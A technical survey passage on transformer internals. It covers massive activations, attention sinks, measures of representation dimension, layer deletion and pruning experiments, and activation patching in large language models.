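*Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) measured the hidden state before every attention and MLP sublayer of Llama 3.1 8B, at the last position of 1,000 text samples. The distance between successive states increased most steeply in the last third of the model, but the cosine similarity between them also rose with depth, so the late steps were longer yet changed the state's direction less. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that in the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the vectors that sublayers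 add to the residual stream shrink sharply relative to the stream near the middle of the model.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

The 4.5% figure for GPT-2 XL leaves out the first position, where the state grows enormously in the first few layers. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a handful of values, called massive activations, can be 100,000 times larger than others. In Llama 2 7B, they occurred in only two of the stream's coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. By the usual test, given in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), a model has massive activations if its largest value exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median.

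*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced where these values come from. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in layer 2 adds them to the running sum, where they stay through the middle of the model until the MLP in layer 31 of 32 cancels them by adding nearly opposite values. In Qwen3 8B, they appear in layer 7 and disappear in the last two of 36 layers.

The MLP that creates them works like an amplifier for one direction. In an affected coordinate $k$, its output is approximately

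$$m_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot x)^2$$

where $x$ is the normalised state, $s$ is a direction that nearly all affected coordinates share, and $\lambda_k$ is a very large constant. Doubling the component of $x$ along $s$ therefore quadruples the output, and all the affected coordinates spike together in fixed proportions. The first token almost always triggers this because it can attend only to itself. Attention there applies the same linear map in every text, and this map pushes the state towards $s$. In the seven models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues checked, at least 98% of vocabulary tokens produced massive activations when they came first. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for a simpler trigger, a single coordinate of the MLP's input crossing a threshold.

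Normalisation then makes such states almost identical. If a state has 4,096 entries, one equal to 1,000 and the rest equal to 1 or −1, RMSNorm turns the large entry into about 64 and the others into about 0.06 or −0.06, so the large entry dominates the next sublayer's input. The attention keys at these positions therefore hardly vary between texts, so a head can easily learn to attend to these positions by default.

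An attention sink is a position that receives a lot of attention regardless of what its token means. A head's attention weights must add up to one, even when the text contains nothing useful for that head to copy. In that case, the head can put most of the weight on a sink, whose value vector is close to zero, and add almost nothing to the residual stream.

A model can do without massive activations, although Sun, Chen and colleagues describe them as indispensable. In later experiments, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch. In the standard model, the largest activation was 3,818 and the perplexity was 10.1. With a different arrangement of the normalisation, the largest activation was 92 and the perplexity was 10.0, while the share of attention sinks fell only from 46% to 42%. Training without weight decay pushed the largest activation above 12,000,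 but perplexity was slightly worse. A trained model may still depend on its own massive activations, but their size is a poor indicator of how much they contribute.

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) attributes this freedom in size to the normalisation before each sublayer. In the example with 4,096 entries, raising the large entry from 1,000 to 2,000 would barely change its normalised value, because that entry already accounts for most of the state's length.

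These values can distort both average lengths and comparisons of direction. If a prompt has one state of length 1,000 and 99 of length 10, the mean length is 19.9, almost twice the length of most of the states. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although they share only the large first entry. Belrose and colleagues had to remove two outlier coordinates to get an informative comparison of layers in Pythia 12B.

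Many studies drop the first position. This may not be enough, because full stops and line breaks can also carry massive activations, and *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found that some models have further sinks that behave differently from the one at the first token. It is safer to look for affected positions in each model, report results with and without them, and summarize lengths with medians.

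### Effective rank and intrinsic dimension

A set of hidden states may use only a few of the stream's thousands of dimensions. Effective rank estimates how many directions share the variation. One version starts from the singular values $\sigma_j$ of a matrix that has one state per row, and calculates

$$p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}, \qquad H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j, \qquad \text{effective rank} = e^H$$

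The entropy $H$ is high when many directions contribute equally. If ten directions contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, the effective rank is 10.

One long state can distort the effective rank even more. Suppose the 100 states in the earlier example are all at right angles to one another. The 99 ordinary states alone have an effective rank of 99. Adding the long state, which contributes 99% of the sum of squares, lowers the effective rank to 1.1.

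In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved that if the first state has squared length $M$, the largest squared singular value of the matrix of states is at least $M$. In six models, the entropy of a prompt's states dropped when the first state became very long. When they removed the first layer's MLP write at the first position in Llama 3 8B, the normalised entropy of the states stayed at 0.4–0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The attention sinks at that position also disappeared.

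Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues conclude that models mix information in roughly the first 20% of layers, compress it until about 85% of the depth, and then refine it for the prediction. In support, they show that classifiers trained on the states do best at 25–75% of the depth, while the logit lens keeps getting better at predicting the next token up to the last layer. But they also show, with a theorem and an ablation, that the drop in entropy comes mainly from one long state, so the drop doesn't establish that the model has compressed the information at the other positions.

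Intrinsic dimension is how many numbers we need to specify a state's place within the set. Points on a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one angle is enough, but an effective rank of 2, because the circle extends equally in two directions.

The usual estimators compare distances between neighbours. In a high-dimensional set, a point's second-nearest neighbour tends to be only slightly further away than its nearest. If these distances are $r_2$ and $r_1$, the TwoNN estimator is essentially

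$$\hat d = \frac{1}{\text{mean of } \ln(r_2/r_1)}$$

An estimate of 20 means that the second neighbour is typically about 5% further away than the first. A related estimator, GRIDE, compares more distant neighbours, such as the 32nd and the 64th, which makes it less sensitive to noise.

### The peak in the middle layers

These estimates of dimension tend to rise and then fall through a model's layers. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) reported a peak in the intermediate layers. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) found a peak across five language models and three datasets. States from the high-dimensional layers of one model could be used to predict those of another, and models in which the high-dimensional phase began earlier were better at predicting text. According to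 Kowshik and Loftus's summary in *Transformer Stages* (2024), the peak was absent in untrained models and for random text. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the peak is where a model first forms a full abstract representation of its input.

Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) found that dimension peaks in the middle layers on several classification and reasoning datasets. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) found a mid-depth peak in every model it tested, though the OLMo, Pythia and Qwen models had a second peak near the final layer. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated a peak dimension of about 19–22 in six smaller models, or 1–3% of the residual stream's width.

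This seems to contradict the entropy results, in which the middle layers are the most compressed, but the two kinds of study collect different states. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used every position of one prompt, including the first, while studies of intrinsic dimension usually use the last position of thousands of prompts. When Schulte and Rügamer calculated an entropy for last-position states, it rose in the early layers and fell in later ones, as intrinsic dimension does.

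Schulte and Rügamer nevertheless argue that the estimates don't measure intrinsic dimension. A typical network layer can stretch distances only by a limited factor, and they prove that such a map cannot raise the true dimension of a set. If the estimates rise from one layer to the next, they must be wrong by an amount that changes between layers.

The proof doesn't quite fit the usual measurement in language models, because the state at the last position depends on the previous layer's states at all positions. All prompts of the same length that end in "the" start with the same vector at the last position. Attention then brings in information from the rest of each prompt, so these states can spread into more dimensions without contradicting the theorem. Schulte and Rügamer's second argument avoids this problem. A model can receive only countably many token sequences, so the possible states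 are isolated points, and the true dimension of such a set is zero at every layer.

The measurements are still useful, because researchers care about how states spread out at distances they can observe. For example, a limited sample of points from an extremely long, narrow ribbon looks one-dimensional. If a layer stretches the ribbon's width a thousandfold, the estimated dimension may rise to two, even though the true dimension was always two. The higher estimate still reflects a real change, because the variation across the ribbon's width is no longer negligible.

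In the three language models that Schulte and Rügamer tested, all neighbours moved apart by similar amounts in the early layers. If the two nearest neighbours of a point are at distances of 1 and 1.1, the estimated dimension is about 10. If both distances grow by 1, to 2 and 2.1, the estimate rises to about 20. Longer states alone wouldn't raise the estimate, because doubling every distance leaves the ratios unchanged. Schulte and Rügamer think the estimates mainly reflect how evenly the variation is spread over different directions, which would explain why the estimates track the entropy so closely.

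The measured dimension also depends on the choice of text. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, compared states at nouns and prepositions in Qwen3-8B, using 10,000 samples of each. Nouns had a higher intrinsic dimension in nearly every layer, but the noun samples contained more than 2,600 different words and the preposition samples only about 43. When they used 25 words from each class, with 400 samples per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

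This is because states for the same word cluster together. The estimator used each state's 64th and 128th nearest neighbours. The 43 prepositions have on average 233 samples each, so these neighbours can all be the same word in other contexts. The 2,600 nouns have only about four samples each, so nearly all the neighbours have to be other words. The first comparison therefore measured variation within words for prepositions but between words for nouns. For $N$ samples spread evenly over $n$ words, the estimate begins to shift from within-word to between-word variation when the number of samples per word, $N/n$, falls to $k$, the distance rank of the further neighbour. This rule matched the data at all six values of $k$ that Osman and colleagues tried.

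### Three phases in the subspaces that lenses read

A different approach is to ask which directions of the state a trained lens relies on, and how these directions change with depth. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote each lens as a correction to the logit lens, replacing the state $h$ with

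$$(I + A_l)\,h + b_l$$

before decoding it. For each layer, they found the directions of $h$ to which $A_l$ responds most strongly and kept a number equal to 5%, 10% or 15% of the stream's width. Together, these directions form the layer's readout subspace.

They compared the subspaces of neighbouring layers by their principal angles, which measure how far one subspace is tilted against the other. The score is the average cosine of these angles. It is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are completely at right angles. For example, two planes through the origin in ordinary space always share a line, so one of their principal angles is zero. If the planes meet at 60 degrees, the other angle is 60 degrees and the score is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75.

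In all eight models, the similarity rose over the first layers, stayed high through the middle and fell towards the end. Lombardo and colleagues used the bends in this curve to divide the model into three phases:

| | First phase | Middle phase | Last phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the depth | 19.8% | 59.0% | 21.2% |
| Layers gained per extra layer of depth, Qwen2.5 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
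| Layers gained per extra layer of depth, OLMo2 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| How often the logit lens's top token is the final one | About 1% | 3–10% | 30–50% |

The shares in the first row are averages over these eight models. Deeper models mostly have a longer middle phase, so the first and last phases should take up a smaller share of a deeper model. This is another reason not to apply one model's boundaries to another as fixed percentages.

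The effective rank of the states also rises during the first phase and then levels off in seven of the eight models. Writes are nearly at right angles to the stream throughout, but in the last phase they become up to ten times longer and, in most models, concentrate on fewer directions. Lombardo and colleagues conclude that a model first gathers candidates for the next token, then selects among them, and finally writes the selected token in a form that the unembedding can use. On this account, most of the extra layers in deeper models select among candidates.

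The method is likely to find three phases because it looks for exactly one bend in each half of the model. The fall in similarity near the end might come partly from the lens. As the states approach the form used by the unembedding, the lens has less to correct, so $A_l$ becomes small and its strongest directions may be fairly arbitrary. These problems don't explain why the middle phase grows with depth, which makes that the most interesting result. But it shows only that the lenses read similar directions for longer, not that the model is choosing between candidates.

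The evidence for early candidates is that, in the two 32-billion-parameter models, the trained lens's top token after the first layer matched the model's final top token at about 20% of positions, though the paper also gives a range of 28–33% for first-layer accuracy. The logit lens found almost none of these tokens. Lombardo and colleagues infer that the prediction is present from the start, but in directions that the unembedding doesn't read.

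A simpler possibility is that the trained map has learned which token usually follows the current one, or that it falls back on common tokens, as the tuned lens may have done in Gupta and colleagues' study. Either would produce correct guesses even if the model had not yet begun to compute the prediction. Training the same kind of lens on the bare embeddings would show how much of the 20% comes from these two effects.

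### What carries over from layer to layer

Fernando and Guitchounts also followed single coordinates of the stream through Llama 3.1 8B. For each coordinate, they correlated its values in one state with its values in the next across the 1,000 text samples. The correlations were above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose with depth. Most coordinates also tended to keep the same sign.

They found this continuity surprising because the stream's coordinates are supposed to have no special status. But it follows from the running sum. If a coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and a layer adds an independent amount with standard deviation $s$, the old and new values have a correlation of

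$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

Even a write with $s = 0.75$ leaves a correlation of 0.8. The same formula holds for any direction in the stream, so high correlations don't show that individual coordinates are meaningful. Repeating the measurement after a random rotation would show whether the original coordinates are special.

Neighbouring states can also be very similar even when the first and last states point in very different directions. For example, each layer of a 48-layer model might make the stream 4.5% longer by adding a vector at right angles to it and to all earlier additions. Neighbouring states would then have a cosine similarity of 0.96, but the first and last would have a similarity of only 0.12, an angle of 83 degrees.

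Fernando and Guitchounts report one result that seems to go against continuity. In the early layers, mutual information between successive states fell sharply even as the correlations rose. Mutual information measures how much knowing one value reduces uncertainty about another, and they suggest that the fall reflects the model reorganising its information. However, their printed formula sums probability densities without multiplying by the size of the intervals. True mutual information doesn't depend on scale, but if their code follows that formula, the result can fall simply because the values get larger, which they did.

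### From the current token to the next one

The embedding of the current token stays in the running sum unless a later layer cancels it, so we can ask how long a state continues to resemble its own token. Lys and colleagues checked the late switch they had found in Gemma-2-2B without relying on the closest vocabulary matches. They drew a line from the embedding of the input token, $e_{\text{in}}$, to that of the next token, $e_{\text{out}}$, and measured how far along it each state lies. In standard notation, this is

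$$t = \frac{(h - e_{\text{in}})\cdot(e_{\text{out}} - e_{\text{in}})}{\|e_{\text{out}} - e_{\text{in}}\|^2}$$

which is 0 at the input token and 1 at the next one. For example, if the two embeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the state (0.6, 0.8) has moved 60% of the way. The average moved from the input side to the output side in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B as well, though at different depths.

The clusters that Osman and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B support the same conclusion, without comparing states with vocabulary vectors. In the early and middle layers, almost all of a state's nearest neighbours were other occurrences of the same word. In the last layers, this share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the samples with the most varied vocabulary. Both results suggest that states stay grouped by their current token through much of the model, even as the layers add information from the context.

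The measure $t$ ignores everything at right angles to the line. With a third coordinate, (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 50) would both score 60%, although the second state barely resembles either token. A lasting resemblance to the input token also doesn't show that the model still uses it. The part of a late state that points towards "musical" could be a leftover that no later layer reads, or it could carry the word's identity to later positions. To distinguish these cases, we would have to change the state and see whether the output changes.

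## Removing, skipping and swapping layers

The simplest way to test whether a model needs a layer is to run the model without it. A layer only adds to the stream, so we can set its write to zero and the state passes through unchanged. The later layers then compute their own writes from the altered stream. Researchers call this zero ablation, or deleting, dropping or skipping the layer, and they call it pruning when they remove the layer permanently. A milder version, mean ablation, replaces the write with its average over many texts.

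Researchers swap two neighbouring layers by running the upper one first. Both layers still add to the residual stream, but each receives an input it would not normally get. Researchers use deletion to test whether the output depends on a layer at all, and swapping to test whether it depends on the order of the layers.

We can treat the attention write and the MLP in the two-number example as separate layers. The attention layer always adds (0, 2). The MLP is one neuron that computes $\max(0, h_2 - h_1)$ and writes (1, 1) times the result. In the normal order, the state ends at (2, 3) and token B leads by 0.392. If the neuron runs first, it receives (1, 0) and writes nothing, so the state ends at (1, 2) and B leads by 0.632. Deleting the neuron has the same effect as this swap, because the neuron is active only after the attention layer has written.

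### The idea of an ensemble

These experiments began with image classifiers. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) describes a residual network with $n$ layers as a collection of $2^n$ paths, each of which goes through some layers and around the others. Deleting a layer removes half of the paths. The paper proposes that the network behaves like an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined, which performs almost as well without a few of its members.

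In a network with 54 residual modules, deleting almost any single module made no noticeable difference. Deleting any layer of VGG, a network without residual connections, reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting or shuffling more modules of the residual network raised its error smoothly. With ten modules gone, the error was still only around 0.2, although just one path in about a thousand remained. (The paper puts it at one in a million, which seems to be a slip, since $2^{44}/2^{54}$ is about 0.001.)

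Each layer responds nonlinearly to the sum of everything before it, so the paths are not really separate models. Counting paths also can't explain why some layers matter more than others, because deleting any layer removes exactly half the paths. In language models these differences are large. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the deletion test on a transformer, the first layer was crucial, but removing any other barely raised perplexity.

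### What survives in language models

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Lee and colleagues deleted each layer in turn and swapped each neighbouring pair in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. A deletion or swap left 72% to 95% of the top predictions unchanged, with the first layer as the main exception. In the middle layers, swaps did less damage than deletions. Changes near the end also did damage, and in some models, though not in GPT-2, swapping the last two layers was as harmful as deleting the first. The wider study covered 16 models, including some from the Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families.

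A survival rate of 95% per token is less impressive for long answers. If each token independently had a 5% chance of changing, a 100-token answer would stay the same only 0.6% of the time. Many changed tokens would be harmless synonyms, but in a calculation a single wrong digit can make the rest wrong.

### Two ways a deletion can mislead

Deleting a layer can have a small effect even if the layer contributed a lot, because later layers may compensate for the loss. This is called self-repair. Suppose layer 10 puts "Seattle" 3 logits further ahead of "Portland", and layer 20 adds 1 more. If we delete layer 10, layer 20 receives a state in which the two cities are tied, and it might add 3 instead of 1. The lead then falls only from 4 to 3. To detect the repair, we can subtract layer 10's write from the final state while keeping layer 20's write at its original value. The lead then falls to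 1, and the difference between the two results, 2 logits, is the amount of repair. Redundancy can also hide a layer's contribution. If two layers write much the same thing, removing one may do little harm even though removing both would do a lot.

Conversely, severe damage from deleting a layer does not show that the layer did something sophisticated. Later layers were trained only on states that include its output, so without it they may receive states unlike any in training. If a layer added the same vector on every text, that vector would carry no information about the text, yet deleting the layer could ruin the output of every later layer. Mean ablation would do no harm in this case. Massive activations come close to this example, because deleting the layer that adds them also disturbs the attention sinks in much later layers.

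The first layer is probably a case of this too. Without it, the models that Lad and colleagues tested spread their probability over very many tokens. They regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding that converts token vectors into the form the rest of the model uses. That seems right, but they go too far in saying that the layer's output depends only on the current token, because its attention can read earlier positions.

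### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements and proposed that a model processes text in four stages:

| Stage | What the layers do | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join neighbouring tokens into words and names | Deletions and swaps do severe damage, and attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build features of the text from its context | Classifiers recover meaning increasingly well, but the logit lens remains uncertain |
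| Prediction ensembling | Turn the features into plausible next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear, and the logit lens approaches the output |
| Residual sharpening | Remove features that no longer help | Neurons that suppress particular tokens take over, and MLP writes get longer |

For the first stage, they found an attention head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B that connects the pieces of split words such as "shenanigans". For the second, they trained classifiers to recognise whether a word like "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. The classifiers' accuracy peaked in the middle layers.

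The evidence for the last two stages comes mostly from counting two kinds of neurons. Prediction neurons directly raise the logits of a few tokens and hardly affect the rest, while suppression neurons strongly lower the logits of a few. Prediction neurons appear around the middle of the model and are most common about 85% of the way through, after which suppression neurons outnumber them.

Swaps provide separate evidence for a change near the middle of the network. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B, Lad and colleagues compared an MLP's output after a swap with the normal outputs of that MLP and its neighbours. In the second stage, an MLP that ran one place early produced an output similar to that of the MLP it displaced. In the third, its output kept its usual direction, nearly at right angles to its neighbours' outputs. The MLPs therefore seem partly interchangeable before the middle and more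 specialised after it.

The evidence that neurons act as an ensemble is weaker. Classifiers that used several prediction or suppression neurons were better at predicting whether the next token would end in "-ing" than classifiers that used one. But classifiers usually improve with more informative inputs, whether or not the model combines those inputs that way.

The name of the fourth stage is also doubtful. Running a block of five late layers twice did make the output more confident, as the word "sharpening" suggests. But in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens and found that probability on the plausible answers dips in the last layers of almost every model they tested, and that the distribution becomes more spread out. The conference version of Lad and colleagues' paper, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, calls the stage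 "residual calibration" instead. Calibration can mean either raising or lowering confidence, so the new name fits both results.

Lad and colleagues present the stages as a hypothesis. They warn that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer may take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern. Deletion experiments alone show only that models are sensitive to losing layers at either end and robust to losing layers in the middle.

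### Late layers mostly serve the current token

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts looked at what skipping a layer does to the layers above it. If layer $l$ normally writes $w_l$, and writes $\bar w_l$ when the model skips an earlier layer, the effect on layer $l$ is

$$\frac{\|w_l - \bar w_l\|}{\|w_l\|}$$

If a layer normally writes (3, 4) and now writes (3, 1), for example, the change has length 3 and the original output has length 5, so the effect is 3/5, or 0.6. The recorded value is the largest effect over all positions and prompts, to avoid missing layers that matter only occasionally.

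Skipping a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B changed what many later layers added to the residual stream. Skipping one in the second half affected later layers much less but changed the model's predictions about as much. The late layers therefore seem to make important corrections to the prediction without building much on one another.

They then skipped each layer only up to a randomly chosen position and measured what changed at later positions. Layers in the second half had almost no effect there, except for a few near the top. We should expect some decline, because the last layers have little or no attention above them to carry what they write to later positions. But this doesn't explain a sharp drop at the middle, where half the layers remain.

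Csordás and colleagues also tried subtracting what a layer adds to the residual stream from the input of one later layer at a time, without letting the change spread. This shows which later layers use that addition directly. For effects on later tokens, only scattered pairs of layers stood out, and they were not always close together.

Two properties of the writes change at about the same depth. Their size relative to the stream drops, most steeply for attention, and the writes grow again in the last few layers. The cosine similarity between a layer's write and the stream is near zero at the first layer, positive for a short stretch, then mostly negative until the middle, where it turns positive. Csordás and colleagues interpret negative values as the layer erasing features and positive values as the layer strengthening them. This is a rough guide, because a write that only lengthens the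 stream doesn't change the prediction, and a single cosine can't show whether some features gained more than others.

Many of these plots use only ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. The low values are more trustworthy than such a small sample would usually make them, because a low maximum means no sampled position showed a large effect. Still, ten problems could easily miss a rare use of the late layers.

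The pattern was similar in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, and weaker in Qwen 3 8B and 14B. By contrast, the layers of Qwen 3 32B make substantial writes throughout the model, and its early layers hardly build on each other's results from earlier positions. It starts to combine information across positions at around layer 40, where a single layer gathers most of what the earlier ones have stored. Not every model therefore divides into a busy first half and a quieter second half, although the late layers of Qwen 3 32B still have little effect on later tokens.

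### Do harder questions use more layers?

A question that takes several steps might need more layers, because each step has to wait for the result of the one before. To test this, Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score,

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

where $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$ on later tokens. The score is an average layer number, weighted by importance. It did not rise with the difficulty of competition math problems or with the number of steps in factual questions, though they tested only 20 examples at each level.

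They also replaced the state at one position with an uninformative average state, to find the layer after which the model no longer needed the original. In an arithmetic problem, the numbers for the later steps stopped mattering at about the same depth as those for the earlier steps, around the middle of Llama 3.1 8B. If the model had worked through the steps in order, it should have needed the later numbers until a deeper layer. The result was less clear for a two-step factual question, and there is other evidence that models do chain some steps within a single answer.

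The depth score can also miss a change. If layers 10, 20 and 30 have effects of 1, 2 and 1, the score is 20. If a harder question raises all three effects to 2, the score is still 20, although the model depends more on layers 10 and 30.

Curth and colleagues found signs of such a change. They gave models stories such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth" and had them complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The stories contained between two and ten relationships, and every answer was a single token. In some larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens first showed correct answers several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Activation patching suggested that models generally start to combine information across the text in earlier layers when the chain of relationships is longer. In that case, an average layer number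 would not rise and might fall.

Curth and colleagues call this evidence limited, but it was clearer in GPT-2 and Pythia models they had fine-tuned on the task. In contrast, Csordás and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic and found only a marginal change, limited to the last one or two tokens before the answer. However, small transformers they trained on arithmetic from scratch did use more layers for later steps. The architecture therefore allows a model to use more depth for harder problems, though ordinary pretraining may do little to reinforce this.

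In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) extended the work to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They defined effective depth as the point where a model switches from building features to refining its prediction. Effective depth stayed at about the same share of all layers in larger models, in models trained to write long chains of reasoning, and on harder tasks.

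The three measures Hu and colleagues use to locate the switch disagree. For Qwen2.5-14B on GSM8K, the switch comes at 65% of the depth by the cosine between writes and the residual stream, 85% by the KL divergence of the logit lens's prediction from the model's output, and 96% by the overlap between the top five tokens of each. For one small reasoning model, the KL measure gave 7% on GSM8K but 75% and 89% on the other two datasets. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the lens measures are somewhat unstable. Their results can rule out a large shift in the switch's depth as problems get harder, but probably not a shift of a few layers.

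### What deeper models do with the extra layers

Csordás and colleagues found that deeper models tended to score higher on benchmarks across 132 models, even after accounting for width. To find out whether the extra layers do anything new, they compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's states from the smaller model's. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as layer 14 in the small model and layer 24 in the large one. They concluded that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

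This is plausible, but the experiment covered only one pair of models. A map can also predict most of a state but not the small part that is new. The error was relative to the length of the state vector, so a few very large coordinates could dominate it.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) offers a modern version of the ensemble idea that would explain why more layers help. In Pythia models, most middle layers turn the state by a small angle that is roughly inversely proportional to the model's depth. The updates from successive layers also have little in common, which is hard to reconcile with steps along a smooth path. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest that many layers make a similar correction, each with its own error, and that the errors partly cancel.

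Averaging $n$ independent errors of the same size divides the expected squared error by $n$. If a model's layers average errors in this way, the part of its loss that depends on depth should be inversely proportional to the number of layers. A formula fitted to about 200 results from the Chinchilla models found this part to be inversely proportional to depth raised to the power of 1.2, with an uncertainty of 0.3. However, small networks trained to imitate a smooth process also showed a power of about 1 early in training, before it rose to about 3. The fitted power is therefore compatible with averaging but doesn't establish it.

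### Rearranging the middle layers

If the middle layers really were similar, a model should cope with having them in a different order. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, tried several arrangements on Llama 2 7B without any retraining. Here they are in order of damage, from least to most:

| Change to the middle layers | How the layers run |
|---|---|
| Looped parallel | All at once on the same input, with the averaged result fed back in several times |
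| Random order | One after another, shuffled |
| Reverse order | One after another, from top to bottom |
| Parallel | All at once on the same input, with the results averaged |
| Skip | Not at all |
| Repeat | The centre layer runs in place of every other one |

Running the middle layers in the wrong order worked better than skipping them, so they can still contribute when their input comes from an unusual place. Repeating one layer was much worse than skipping, so the middle layers are not copies of one another. This is consistent with the averaging idea, because copies would all make the same error and averaging would not cancel it. The improvement from looping is more informative, because it suggests that the layers build on each other's results to some extent. In a single parallel pass, no middle layer can use what another has written, but in a loop it can from the second round on.

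Running layers in parallel did little harm to the model's performance, except on GSM8K. Mathematical and abstract reasoning also declined fastest under most of the other changes.

### Pruning, and what retraining restores

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed whole blocks of layers. They chose the block whose input and output pointed in the most similar directions, using the angular distance

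$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}\right)$$

where $x$ is the state that enters the block and $y$ the state that leaves it. An angle of 18 degrees gives a distance of 0.1. The best candidates were usually deep in the model, though never the last layer. After the removal, they "healed" the model with a small amount of fine-tuning on ordinary web text.

On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, accuracy stayed nearly flat as layers were removed, then dropped sharply to chance after the loss of about 45–55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. Healing moved these limits only slightly. But the next-token loss rose steadily with every layer removed, and any pruning reduced scores on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. A flat MMLU score therefore shows that the model can still choose the right letter, but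 gives little information about what else it has lost.

Later work has confirmed that math is especially sensitive to layer removal. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on math questions depends on layers across more of the network than accuracy on HellaSwag does. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing a single layer from Qwen, Llama and Mistral models could sharply reduce math or coding performance, while the ability to summarise articles mostly survived. The critical layers differed between models.

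One explanation is that small errors accumulate over a long answer. One test of this required only the first token of the answer to simple problems such as (7 + 5) − 6. Removing a layer near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B still reduced accuracy substantially, so the damage extends to the arithmetic itself. Removing layer 23 from Qwen caused many more parenthesis-matching errors in code. Text quality did not reliably reflect these losses. Qwen and Llama still wrote fluently after removals near their critical layers, whereas Mistral without layer 24 gave valid answers and then rambled.

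Retraining helps to show whether a model got worse because it lost the removed layers' computation or because the later layers now receive unfamiliar inputs. If unfamiliar inputs are the main cause, a little fine-tuning should repair most of the damage. Gromov and colleagues found roughly this for next-token loss, which returned to near its original level after at most 328 million tokens of training.

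Mathematics scores recovered much less. Shrestha and colleagues retrained all the weights of pruned models on the unpruned models' solutions to GSM8K training problems. Llama's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning, and Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%. Mistral's reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%. More data may not close the gap, since a separate Llama model that had lost half its layers kept only 49% of its baseline GSM8K score even after training on about 94 billion tokens. The remaining layers apparently could not easily learn the computations that the removed layers had performed.

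## Tracing one answer by replacing hidden states

Activation patching is a more precise way to find where a particular fact enters a prediction than deleting a layer, which removes everything the layer does. Researchers run a model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copy a single hidden state from one run into the other, and then run the remaining layers. If the answer changes to match the run the state came from, that state contained enough information about the difference between the prompts to change the answer.

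### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

Suppose the clean prompt is "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and the corrupted prompt is "Babe Ruth plays the sport of", so the answers are "basketball" and "baseball". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs. In the first, the model reads the clean prompt and we save its hidden states. The second run, on the corrupted prompt, gives a baseline. The third also uses the corrupted prompt, but we overwrite one state with the saved state from the same position and layer. If $d$ is the logit of "basketball" minus the logit of "baseball", the usual score is

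$$\text{score} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

The score is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it restores the whole difference. It is negative if the patch makes the correct answer even less likely relative to the other answer.

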